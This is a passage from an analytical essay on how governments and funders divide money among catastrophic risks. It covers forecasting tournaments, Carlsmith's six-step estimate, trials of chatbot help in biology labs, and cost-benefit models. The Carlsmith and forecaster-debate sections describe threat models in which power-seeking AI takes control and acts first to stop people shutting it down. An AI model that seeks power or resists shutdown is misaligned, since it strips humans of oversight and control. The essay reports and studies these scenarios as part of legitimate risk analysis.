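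A measurable goal doesn't guarantee money. Congress left its 2005 asteroid goal unfunded for years, though the goal did let anyone see how far behind NASA was and gave supporters of NEO Surveyor a legal duty to cite. MacArthur's specific aim had the opposite effect, because it showed that the foundation was unlikely to succeed. Goals probably help most when a known amount of work will achieve them. Astronomers can estimate how many large asteroids they haven't found, but there is no similar count of the work left to do on nuclear war.

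In these four cases, the best predictor of lasting funding seems to be whether an agency has a regular budget and its own reasons to want the work. NASA had both by 2019. The stockpile and BARDA kept their post-COVID-19 increases, while the much larger plan of 2021 got almost no money. The two AI institutes continued after the governments that founded them left office. The empty White House pandemic office shows that creating an agency on paper isn't enough if nobody with power wants it to function.

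Four risks are too few to prove that permanent agencies sustain funding, and the cause may run the other way, because governments create permanent agencies for problems they already intend to keep paying for. Agencies also sustain bad programmes as easily as good ones, as the stockpile did with anthrax vaccine.

Still, someone who has a government's attention for a few months after a disaster would probably do better to ask for a modest permanent team than for a large sum that expires. The White House accord has no such team. IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* reports doubts about whether the government could independently check the companies' systems, and an administration that lost interest in the accord could abandon it without having to repeal anything.

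## How likely is each catastrophe, and how far can the estimates be trusted?

A minister choosing between a telescope and a vaccine stockpile would want to know how likely an asteroid or a pandemic is to kill a large part of humanity. Astronomers can estimate the asteroid risk fairly precisely. The estimates for an engineered pandemic or an AI that escapes human control are the opinions of a few dozen people, and they differ by a factor of ten or even a hundred.

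### Where the numbers come from

Judging by old craters and the number of objects in nearby orbits, an asteroid at least a kilometre wide hits the Earth about once every 500,000 years, which is a chance of about 0.02% per century. Astronomers have now found about 95% of these objects and don't expect any of them to hit us this century. The remaining risk comes from the undiscovered 5%, so the chance of an impact this century is only about 0.001%, or one in 100,000.

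Natural pandemics also have a historical record, but it is harder to interpret. In *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, Williams reports that teams in a 2022 forecasting tournament usually began with a 0.3% to 0.35% annual chance of a disease killing more than 1% of humanity within five years, as the 1918 influenza did. At that rate, the chance of another such pandemic by 2100 is 20% to 24%.

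The forecasters' estimates were much lower. The median expert on biological risk said 8%, and the median superforecaster (someone with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) said under 4%. They started from history, but disagreed about how far back to count and whether to believe death tolls from many centuries ago. Their estimates depended mostly on their judgement about modern medicine, and most of them thought that vaccines, antibiotics and better hygiene had made mass death less likely.

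There is even less data on nuclear catastrophe. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*, most forecasters put its historical rate at zero, because Hiroshima and Nagasaki were far too small to meet the tournament's definition. Some then used the "rule of three": if something hasn't happened in *n* years, we can be about 95% confident that its yearly chance is below 3/*n*. After 77 years, that gives a limit of about 4% a year. But a 4% yearly chance would make a catastrophe by 2100 almost certain, so the absence of one so far rules out very little.

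Forecasters therefore break the problem into parts, such as how close Cold War false alarms came to starting a war, whether commanders would aim at cities, and how badly smoke would damage harvests. Scientists can model the damage from smoke, but nobody can test the models, and the results depend on how many weapons explode, where, and in what season. Some forecasters thought even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, while others doubted that a global war would cause one.

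For AI, every part of the calculation is a judgement. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated a chance of about 5% that AI systems that seek power would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He multiplied six probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have happened. He gave 65% to people being able to build sufficiently capable systems by 2070, 80% to strong incentives to use them, and 40% to safe versions being much harder to build than dangerous ones. He gave 65% to some of the systems then seeking power in very damaging ways, 40% to their taking power from nearly all of humanity, and 95% to that being an existential catastrophe.

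Carlsmith's method lets readers see exactly where they disagree with him, but its result is very sensitive to small changes in the inputs. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five figures raises the answer to 12%, and subtracting ten lowers it to below 2%. Hardly anyone can say with confidence whether such a step deserves 40% or 50%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

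### The estimates side by side

The most widely quoted estimates come from *The Precipice* (2020) by Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford. They are his own judgements, and he meant them only to show roughly how large each risk is. He put the total risk of an existential catastrophe by 2120 at one in six.

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) collected the views of 89 superforecasters and 80 experts between June and October 2022. Because forecasts about 2100 can't be scored for decades, the organisers rewarded participants partly for predicting each other's answers. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, compares the tournament's results with Ord's.

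Ord's figures in the table are all for an existential catastrophe by 2120. The others are medians from 2022 unless the row gives another date. "Extinction" includes a fall in the world's population to below 5,000, and "10% die" means at least a tenth of humanity dies within five years.

| Risk | Outcome and deadline | Ord (2020) | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Extinction by 2100 | 10% | 0.38% | 3% |
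| AI | 10% die, by 2100 | – | 2.13% | 12% |
| Engineered pathogens | Extinction by 2100 | 3.3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Engineered pathogens | 10% die, by 2100 | – | 0.8% | 3% |
| Natural pathogens | Extinction by 2100 | 0.01% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Natural pathogens | 10% die, by 2100 | – | 1% | 0.85% |
| Nuclear weapons | Extinction by 2100 | 0.1% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Nuclear weapons | 10% die, by 2100 | – | 4% | 8% |
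| Nuclear weapons | More than 10 million die, by 2045 (2024 survey) | – | 1% | 5% |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and similar | Extinction by 2100 | 0.01% | 0.0043% | – |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and similar | 10% die, by 2100 | – | 0.05% | – |
| All causes | Extinction by 2100 | 16.7% | 1% | 6% |
| All causes | 10% die, by 2100 | – | 9% | 20% |
| Outbreak caused by people | 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, in 2028 (latest survey) | – | 0.2%, both groups together | 0.2%, both groups together |

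The order of the risks depends on how many deaths are being forecast. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to kill everyone. The experts ranked AI first for both outcomes.

Ord's estimates are higher than the superforecasters' partly because he uses a broader definition, which includes a permanent AI takeover that leaves people alive. The definition matters much less for a pandemic, yet his estimate for engineered pathogens is more than 300 times theirs.

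Some of the expert medians come from very few people. About 30 experts answered the AI questions and 13 answered the nuclear ones. Only seven specialists in biological risk completed the final survey, so their median of 1% for extinction from an engineered pathogen could easily have been quite different with another seven.

The institute does not seem to have repeated the whole tournament, and its newer surveys cover smaller events. A yearly chance of 0.2% would add up to about 14% over 75 years. But a tenth of humanity is several thousand times more people than 100,000, so that row isn't directly comparable with the ones above it.

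### What governments put numbers on

RAND, a research organisation that often works for the US government, published its *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* in 2024 to meet a requirement of the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act. The report covers AI, asteroids and comets, severe climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. RAND could give frequencies for asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions. For risks that people create, the report mostly describes what drives them, whether they are growing and how good the evidence is. It gives no overall probability of a catastrophe from AI.

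Britain's 2025 National Risk Register gives likelihoods in five broad bands. It puts a severe pandemic in the band of 5% to 25% within five years, with a "reasonable worst case" of up to 840,000 deaths in Britain. These bands suit floods and power cuts better than global catastrophes. The lowest includes everything below 0.2%, so a one in 1,000 danger gets the same rating as a one in a million danger. The top band for deaths starts at about 1,000, so a disaster that kills 2,000 people gets the same score as one that kills most of the country. The government treats AI as a long-term "chronic" risk, which it discusses separately and without giving a likelihood.

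Leaving out a number is reasonable when nobody has a good estimate, but an official comparing that risk with a pandemic rated at 5% to 25% may treat the missing number as zero.

### Four months of argument

The tournament's organisers hoped that debate would bring the two groups closer. Participants wrote out their reasons, argued in teams and could win money for persuading others, yet few changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing evidence about the future, but less so if they were looking for support for what they already believed. That is easier when forecasts can't be proved wrong for decades. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried everyone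 else was.

The disagreement that Hadshar summarises was hard to settle, because very little that could happen within a few years would prove either side right. Sceptics said that an AI would find it extremely difficult to kill everyone, because millions of people live in remote places and it would have little reason to go after them. They also expected people to defend themselves and to keep AI away from critical systems. Worried participants answered that an AI might act first to prevent people from shutting it down, that it would need to succeed only once, and that people would hand it control of critical systems because that would be more efficient.

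People's wider outlook probably affected their answers too. Participants who gave high probabilities for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war. Similarly, Field found that AI specialists' opinions formed two clusters. One group saw future AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, and the other saw it as an agent likely to develop a drive to preserve itself. Someone with either view can accept a fact that seems to favour the other without changing much else they believe.

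Dropout and slow replies may also help explain the disagreement. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been the most committed. One participant recalled that replies often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten the details of the question. But slow replies can't be the whole explanation. In 2023 the institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics for a longer and more structured discussion, and the two sides still finished far apart.

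### What the forecasters got wrong

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament* checks the forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that now have answers. Forecasting stopped on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters by more. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and experts 8.6%. Across this and three other tests of AI, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

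Across all the resolved questions, however, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups had been too optimistic about green technology, and neither beat a simple rule that extended existing trends. Accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with forecasters' views on long-term risk. The forecasters who best predicted others' answers gave lower estimates of extinction risk, but most of them were superforecasters, who may know one another's views.

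The surprises in AI are still a reason to raise the superforecasters' estimate somewhat. After the tournament, the organisers asked both groups for their estimates on the assumption that AI able to replace human labour would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. Even on that assumption, the two medians differed by a factor of six. Most of the disagreement is about what a very capable AI would do and whether people could stop it, and an AI winning a mathematics medal is poor evidence about either question.

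### Criticism of the methods

Simon Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox reviewed published probabilities of existential hazards in a 2020 article in the journal *Futures*. They compared the methods used to produce them by how rigorous they were, how well they dealt with uncertainty and how useful they were to policymakers. They found no single best method. Their main complaint was that existential risk researchers keep quoting numbers from poor applications of each method when better applications exist.

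Hadshar and Williams both list estimates from an informal survey at a 2008 Oxford conference beside those of the tournament, so an unwary reader could easily give the two equal weight. The survey's organisers, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, warned readers not to take the results too seriously.

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues in his essay series *Exaggerating the Risks* that Ord and others show how an engineered pandemic could be terrible but offer little evidence that it could end humanity's prospects. To do that, it would have to reach isolated communities and defeat every public health measure, and very few groups capable of engineering one would want everyone dead. He thinks a claim this extraordinary should start with a very low probability, which only strong evidence should raise.

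Huw Price puts the burden of proof on people who want to dismiss a warning. He and Thorstad are partly answering different questions, because a danger can be serious enough to investigate even if nobody has justified putting its probability at one in 30. Thorstad persuades me that the published case for Ord's figure is thin, but this doesn't show that the figure is too high. History is a poor guide to a technology that has never existed before, and some of the supporting argument may be unpublished.

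The wording of a question can affect estimates more than any argument about the risk. According to readers of the tournament report, the public's estimates of extinction risk fell by a factor of about a million when the institute asked for odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute replied that experts and superforecasters would probably be less affected, but the tournament hadn't tested this.

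Surveys of AI researchers have a similar problem. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam reports that a University College London survey asked more than 4,000 of them, "What worries you most about AI?" Only about 3% named existential risk, far fewer than named malicious use or misinformation. Yet most of Field's much smaller sample agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Both results can be true, because researchers can think a risk deserves concern without naming it as what worries them most. Neither survey is a good source for the probability of extinction.

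### Does AI make a biological catastrophe more likely?

In late 2024, the review *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* found that studies of the subject were few, often speculative and not very transparent about their methods. The evidence has since improved, but the findings are mixed.

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts and 22 skilled forecasters about the chance that people would, by accident or on purpose, cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. (LLMs, or large language models, are the technology behind chatbots.) The median expert estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a written test of laboratory problem-solving.

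Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030. But *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, reports that OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025.

The institute later surveyed 77 people, including superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists, most of whom answered after AI had passed the test. Their median estimate of the probability of a similar event in 2028 was still 0.3%, compared with the 1.5% a year that the earlier group's answers implied. They may not have known about the result, or they may have known and thought it mattered less than the earlier group had supposed. Either way, the earlier group's answers about a hypothetical breakthrough were a poor guide to what the later group thought once it had happened.

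The median expert in the 2025 study put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to carry out a particular piece of advanced laboratory work. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders. These are still opinions, but they suggest that experts consider the extra risk largely preventable.

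*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, worked on complex laboratory tasks for eight weeks between June and August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading chatbots, without the usual safety filters, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Four people in the chatbot group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet-only group.

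So few people succeeded that the trial can't rule out a substantial effect. If the chatbots had doubled the odds of success, a trial like this would have detected it only about 36% of the time. The chatbot group got further through the steps of most tasks. Hong and colleagues later combined the data from all the tasks and estimated that chatbots made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

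The researchers made the work easier than real misuse would be by supplying the laboratory and materials, but harder by limiting participants to eight weeks and not letting them ask anyone for help. Many used the chatbots clumsily, and both groups said that YouTube had helped them most. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that the most advanced AI could do.

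Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked the group of 77 to predict the trial's outcome. The median forecast was that 27% of the chatbot group would succeed. Virologists, who knew the work best, said 40%, and superforecasters said 16%. When 65 of the 77 answered again after learning the result, their median estimate of the chance of a major outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said they would raise it to about 0.7% if a future trial found that chatbots made novices five times as likely to succeed.

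Forecasters have thus underestimated how well AI would do on written tests and overestimated how much it would help beginners in the laboratory. Someone who looks only at test scores will probably overestimate the current danger. But AI has improved a lot since the summer of 2025, and nobody seems to have published a similar laboratory trial with 2026 models.

Most of the evidence on those models comes from their developers. In its February 2026 system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI treated the model, like its other recent ones, as having "High" capability in biology, which it defines as the ability to give meaningful help to a novice trying to create a known threat. OpenAI first applied the label in July 2025 as a precaution, without definitive evidence that a model had reached that level. In June 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 said that Mythos 5 without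 safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed its higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons.

These findings are consistent with the trial. Anthropic's statement is about skilled groups with money, who can recognise a wrong answer and already have laboratory experience, while the trial was about beginners using older models. The companies also set their own thresholds and judge whether a model has crossed them, and outsiders can't check all of the evidence. I think the statements are a good reason to keep safeguards in place, but they don't measure how much the risk has grown.

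### How secrecy and publicity distort the numbers

The organisers of the 2022 tournament left questions about catastrophic pandemics out of the main debate because their funders worried about information hazards. Participants answered these questions in surveys without giving reasons. The figures for AI and nuclear war come with pages of argument that anyone can criticise, but those for the worst pandemics don't, so we don't know why the experts thought extinction from an engineered pathogen was 100 times as likely as the superforecasters did.

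Secrecy can make an estimate too low because other forecasters never hear the most alarming scenarios. It can also make an estimate too high because outsiders can't correct mistakes, as with toxin H. Governments also classify some nuclear near misses, so forecasters who count known incidents are probably counting too few.

Reassuring results may be easier to publish than frightening ones. An advisory board of security and virology experts weighed the dangers of publishing Hong and colleagues' trial before authorising it. Two of the funders were represented on the board, including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies. If the trial had shown that chatbots greatly helped beginners, the board would have had a much harder decision. There is no sign that anyone has suppressed such a result, but readers who see only published trials could become too confident that the danger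 is small.

Publicity probably raises risk estimates more often than it lowers them. People who already think extinction is likely are more willing to spend months studying it, and about 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Frightening estimates also make better headlines than dull ones, and people more easily recall numbers they have heard many times. Some forecasters distrusted research on nuclear winter because many of the scientists had campaigned for arms control. But one team pointed out that the scientists may have started campaigning because their results alarmed them.

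A successful warning can also make its own forecast look wrong. Tournament participants estimated the chance of each catastrophe after allowing for everything people might do to prevent it. Two participants who agreed about how dangerous a technology was could still give very different estimates if one expected governments to act and the other didn't. Williams suggests asking for separate forecasts under different policies, as in the 2025 study of safeguards. Officials could then see how much forecasters expected a law to reduce the risk.

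## How should money and effort be divided among the risks?

Additional money should go wherever it will prevent the most harm, which may be a smaller risk that hardly anyone has worked on. Even if forecasters agreed on the probability of every catastrophe, that wouldn't be enough to decide where to spend it, because an enormous risk may already have plenty of funding, or there may be no useful way to spend more on it.

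### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

A popular way to estimate what the next dollar would do comes from *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* by 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do a lot of good. The framework uses three factors. Scale is the good that solving the whole problem would do. Tractability, which 80,000 Hours calls solvability, is the share of the problem that doubling the resources devoted to it would solve. Neglectedness is the percentage by which one more dollar would increase those resources, which is much larger for a problem that gets $1 million a year than for one that gets $1 billion.

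*Formalizing the cause prioritization framework* writes the factors as ratios:

(good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar) = good done ÷ extra dollar

The percentages cancel, so the equation is true by definition. Its usefulness depends on the estimates people put into it, and tractability is usually the hardest to estimate. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* suggests that doubling the resources might reduce a problem's damage by 10% to 100% where progress is easy, but by only 1% where it is slow. Nobody can look up which of these figures applies to research on controlling advanced AI.

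The framework gives a rule for dividing a budget if we also assume that each doubling of spending solves the same share of a problem, however much people already spend on it. Raising spending from $1 million to $2 million then does as much good as raising it from $1 billion to $2 billion. Economists call this logarithmic returns.

Let *S* be the stakes (the harm to expect at current spending), *T* the tractability and *x* the current spending. The good done by spending is *S* × *T* × ln(*x*) plus a constant, and the value of the next dollar is the slope of that curve, *S* × *T* / *x*. (In this formula, *T* is the share of the problem that a doubling solves, divided by ln 2, or about 0.69.)

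If the next dollar would do more good on one risk than on another, the budget should shift towards it. But the value of the next dollar falls as spending on that risk rises. If that value is *S* × *T* / *x*, where *S* is stakes, *T* is tractability and *x* is spending, the best budget makes it equal for every risk by spending on each in proportion to *S* × *T*. Neglectedness therefore matters for deciding where the next dollar goes, but the best share of the whole budget depends only on stakes and tractability.

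### A worked example

The numbers in this table are invented. A government spends $1,150 million on three risks, and the last column shows how it should divide the same money.

| Risk | Expected deaths | Share of deaths a doubling prevents | Current spending | Deaths the next $1 million prevents | Best spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 million | 1% | $1,000 million | 140 | $500 million |
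| B | 4 million | 2% | $100 million | 1,150 | $400 million |
| C | 1 million | 5% | $50 million | 1,430 | $250 million |

Risk A is the largest and should get the most money overall. But it already has far more than its best share, so the next dollar should go to C, even though C is only a tenth as deadly. Moving to the best division would save about 176,000 more lives at no extra cost to the government.

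Now suppose a documentary about risk C alarms the public, and spending on C doubles to $100 million. The next $1 million spent on C would then prevent only about 720 deaths, so B moves to the top of the ranking, even though C is as dangerous as before. Campaigners who kept using the old figures to argue for more spending on C would be giving bad advice.

Whether the documentary saves lives depends on where the extra $50 million comes from. If it is new money, it prevents 50,000 deaths. If the government takes it from A, about 7,400 more people die of A, but the documentary still saves lives overall. If the government takes it from B, B's budget falls by half and 80,000 more people die of B, so the documentary causes more deaths than it prevents. This is why it mattered a lot whether Congress's biodefence funding after 2001 was new money, as Fauci and Zerhouni claimed.

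### When the simple rule fails

The rule assumes that progress rises smoothly with spending, but some projects have a minimum useful size. A half-built space telescope, for example, can't find asteroids. A small grant to such a project may achieve nothing, while the last dollar needed to finish it does a great deal.

The logarithmic curve is also unrealistic near zero, where it makes the first dollar spent on any problem almost infinitely valuable. Some problems get no money because people looked and found nothing worth doing. Others had money until a funder gave up, as the MacArthur Foundation did with nuclear weapons. In such cases neglect is partly a sign of low tractability, and someone who treats it only as an opportunity will be too optimistic.

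Spending totals can mislead as well. If half of a biodefence budget buys a vaccine that would be useless in most outbreaks, the problem is more neglected than its budget suggests. To measure neglect, a funder would have to count only spending on work similar to what she is considering.

A more basic failure occurs when the projects are very large. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a society would avert every catastrophe for which the benefit of doing so exceeds the cost. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that this can be a mistake when there are several catastrophes, because paying to avert one leaves people poorer, and each further sacrifice then hurts more.

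In Martin and Pindyck's simplest case, two catastrophes are certain to happen unless averted, and each will halve future consumption. Averting either one costs 35% of consumption, now and later. They measure welfare in each period as −1 divided by consumption, so losing a given amount hurts a poor society more than a rich one.

| Choice | Consumption now | Consumption later | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
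| Avert neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5 |
| Avert one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Avert both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

If two identical catastrophes would each cost 35% of consumption to avert, the best choice is to avert only one, even though each project looks worthwhile alone. People would give up as much as 40% of their consumption to avert one catastrophe. After paying for that, they would give up only 33% of what remains to avert the second, which is less than it would cost.

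Picking the best project first and then considering others doesn't always lead to the best policy. In another of their examples, averting the first of three catastrophes costs a third of consumption and is worth half of consumption, while averting either of the others costs a fifth and is worth three-eighths. Averting the first is the best single choice, and averting all three is better still, but the best policy is to avert only the second and third. In general, finding the best policy requires comparing every possible combination, and seven catastrophes have 128 of them.

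Martin and Pindyck used rough numbers to work out which of seven real dangers society should avert. One was a "mega-virus", which they thought would strike about once in 50 years and which a permanent 2% tax on consumption could avert. They compared two attitudes to loss in detail, and averting the virus was worth the tax under both. If society is less averse to large losses, it should also avert nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods and storms, but not a climate catastrophe or earthquakes. If it is more averse, it should add the climate catastrophe to that list and drop bioterrorism and storms. They call the estimates speculative, and their main model suits epidemics better than extinction because it assumes catastrophes can happen repeatedly.

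None of this matters much to a foundation dividing $100 million, which is far too little to make a country noticeably poorer. Martin and Pindyck agree that the usual method works when projects are small and there aren't too many of them. It stops working if a government considers spending several percent of national income on each of several risks. Some economists think a single risk would justify that much.

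### Defences that work against several risks

Dividing a budget by risk also assumes that the risks are separate. AI could help someone cause an epidemic, but it could also help scientists design a vaccine or notice an outbreak sooner. Requiring sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen their customers would protect people against misuse with or without AI, so the money could come from either the AI budget or the biological one. If the office in charge of each budget assumes that the other will pay, the screening won't be funded.

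Martin and Pindyck treat dangers as a single catastrophe if the same policy would avert them, so that everything the policy prevents counts as a benefit. Their example is a policy against nuclear terrorism that also prevents bioterrorism.

In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg group defences by the stage at which they work instead of by the kind of threat. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from reaching a global scale, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone. To cause extinction, a threat has to get past all three.

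The chance of extinction is therefore the three chances multiplied together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dangerous outbreak has a 20% chance of starting this century, a 10% chance of spreading worldwide if it starts, and a 1% chance of killing everyone if it spreads. The chance of extinction is then 0.02%. Halving any one of the three figures cuts it to 0.01%, whether that means reducing the 20% to 10% or the 1% to 0.5%. *Defense in depth*, a summary of the paper, points out that the size of the original figure makes no difference. The money should therefore go to whichever layer is cheapest to improve by a given proportion.

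This holds only if the goal is to prevent extinction. Better prevention or response would also halve the chance of a worldwide outbreak, which could kill billions without killing everyone. A refuge that keeps a few thousand people alive would do almost nothing for those billions. Two funders who accept every number in the example could therefore still choose different layers if their goals differ.

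The layers also affect one another's value. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, give an example with a 10% chance that an engineered disease infects more than 1,000 people and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. If either safer research halved the first chance or an early-warning system halved the second, the total risk would fall by half a percentage point. Both together would reduce it by only three-quarters of a point. Adding up the benefits from separate cost-benefit studies of the two projects would therefore overstate the reduction by a quarter of a point.

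Studies that assess each risk separately undervalue defences that protect against several. Suppose a food reserve costs $100 million and would be worth $60 million to each of three offices, which plan for nuclear war, volcanic eruptions and asteroids. Each office would reject it, although it would be worth $180 million to the country. A government could avoid this by giving one office a budget for resilience against any disaster.

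### What does cost-benefit analysis support?

Many longtermists, who believe that improving the long-term future is a moral priority, want more spending to reduce existential risk because an enormous number of people might live in the future. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that governments should spend much more on this even if they care only about people alive today.

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. Relying mostly on Toby Ord's estimates, they estimate about a 1.85% chance that nuclear war, engineered pandemics or AI will cause one in the next decade. They consider a ten-year package of defences for the United States, including vaccine research, better protective equipment, a network to detect new diseases in wastewater, and research on AI safety. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion and assume it would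 lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points.

American agencies judge whether a safety rule is worthwhile using the value of a statistical life, which they base on what people will pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in their risk of death. Shulman and Thornley use a low figure of $7 million. Their package would save about 181,500 American lives on average, worth $1.27 trillion. They assume that the government pays the full cost at the start and that the benefit arrives only after ten years. Discounted at 7% a year, the benefit is still worth $646 billion, about $517 billion of it to Americans who are already alive.

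The weak point is the assumption that the package would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley support mainly by saying that it seems a low bar. On Ord's figures, the package would have to remove about one-twentieth of the risk to achieve this. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave extinction from any cause only a 1% chance by 2100. If a catastrophe that kills 5 billion people is twice as likely as that, its chance is about 0.26% per decade, and the package would have to remove more than a third of the risk. Each 0.1-point reduction is worth $646 billion, so the package breaks even at about 0.06 points. Someone who trusts the superforecasters could reasonably doubt that it would pay for itself.

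Shulman and Thornley's argument for the pandemic measures alone doesn't depend on these forecasts. One estimate put the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. If a pandemic that bad happens about once a century, it has about a 1% chance each year, and removing a fifth of that chance is worth about $32 billion a year. They think the pandemic measures would cost less than that and achieve more.

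Shulman and Thornley's estimates also show that a risk's budget depends little on its size. Their itemised costs add up to about $320 billion, of which some $300 billion is for biological defences and at most $10 billion for AI, although Ord considers AI three times as likely as engineered pandemics to cause an existential catastrophe. AI research is cheap compared with equipment for a whole country, and some AI policies cost a government almost nothing. For example, Shulman and Thornley recommend that nuclear powers agree to keep AI out of the systems that command their weapons. Negotiating this would take up diplomats' time, which is also scarce.

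A package can pass a cost-benefit test even if some of its parts would fail. The $10 billion for AI might do far more or far less good per dollar than the rest, and the total of $646 billion doesn't show which. A government should test each part separately, after allowing for its overlap with the others.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, reaches much larger numbers for AI. He begins by observing that Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's income in response to COVID-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is higher than that.

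In his model, people choose how much to spend before a single moment of danger. The best share of income, *s*, satisfies this equation:

*s* / (1 − *s*) = (effectiveness of spending) × (risk of extinction) × (value of remaining life ÷ a year's consumption)

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. A life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. With a 1% risk and an effectiveness of only 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%.

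Jones then adds detail to the model. His main case assumes a 1% chance of extinction after ten years and gives no weight to future generations. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's national income would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of national income every year, or more than $13,000 per American. This would only reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Counting one future generation, equal in number to people alive today, raises the best spending level to 29.5% of national income.

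Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones ran the model 10 million times with different ones. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of national income. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs and zero in about 33%, mostly when the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it. Optimal spending can be zero in his model because the first dollar has a finite benefit, unlike under logarithmic returns.

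The 65% depends on the ranges Jones chose for the inputs, such as a risk of extinction anywhere from 0% to 2%, with every value equally likely, so it is not the probability that the United States should spend that much. The estimate of how much spending would reduce the risk is little more than a guess. Jones says he can't give the exact number, according to Gilson (2026), who wrote about the work for Stanford. His result is better evidence that current spending is too low than that 8% would be right, because most of the runs justified far more than the tiny fraction of 1% of national income that AI safety receives.

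There may also be too little useful AI safety work to fund. A government that tried to spend 8% of national income on it next year would run out of qualified researchers almost at once. Jones considers AI in isolation, and Martin and Pindyck's warning applies to spending this large. A country that spent 8% of its income on AI safety would have less left for pandemics, and each further dollar it gave up would be a greater sacrifice.

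Another way to reduce the risk from AI is to develop it more slowly, which costs a government little but may deprive everyone of the benefits of faster progress. In an earlier paper, *The AI Dilemma*, Jones asked how great a chance of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. He found that quite a large chance could be worth accepting if AI also helped people live longer. The case for accepting a high risk is weaker in an extension of that paper, written for non-economists, which allows for a pause to work on safety and for growth that doesn't depend on AI.

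### Is extinction worse than other catastrophes?

Much of the disagreement about priorities would remain even if everyone agreed on the estimates. Ord estimates that full-scale nuclear war has about a 5% chance of happening within a century, but only a 0.1% chance of destroying humanity's long-term prospects. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at about 3.3%.

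If a nuclear war would kill 5 billion people, its expected death toll is 250 million. If an existential pandemic would kill all 8 billion people, its expected death toll is about 270 million. Someone who wants to save as many living people as possible would consider the two about equally important. Someone who mainly wants to prevent the permanent loss of humanity's future would consider the pandemic 33 times as important, though nuclear war could leave survivors more vulnerable to later disasters.

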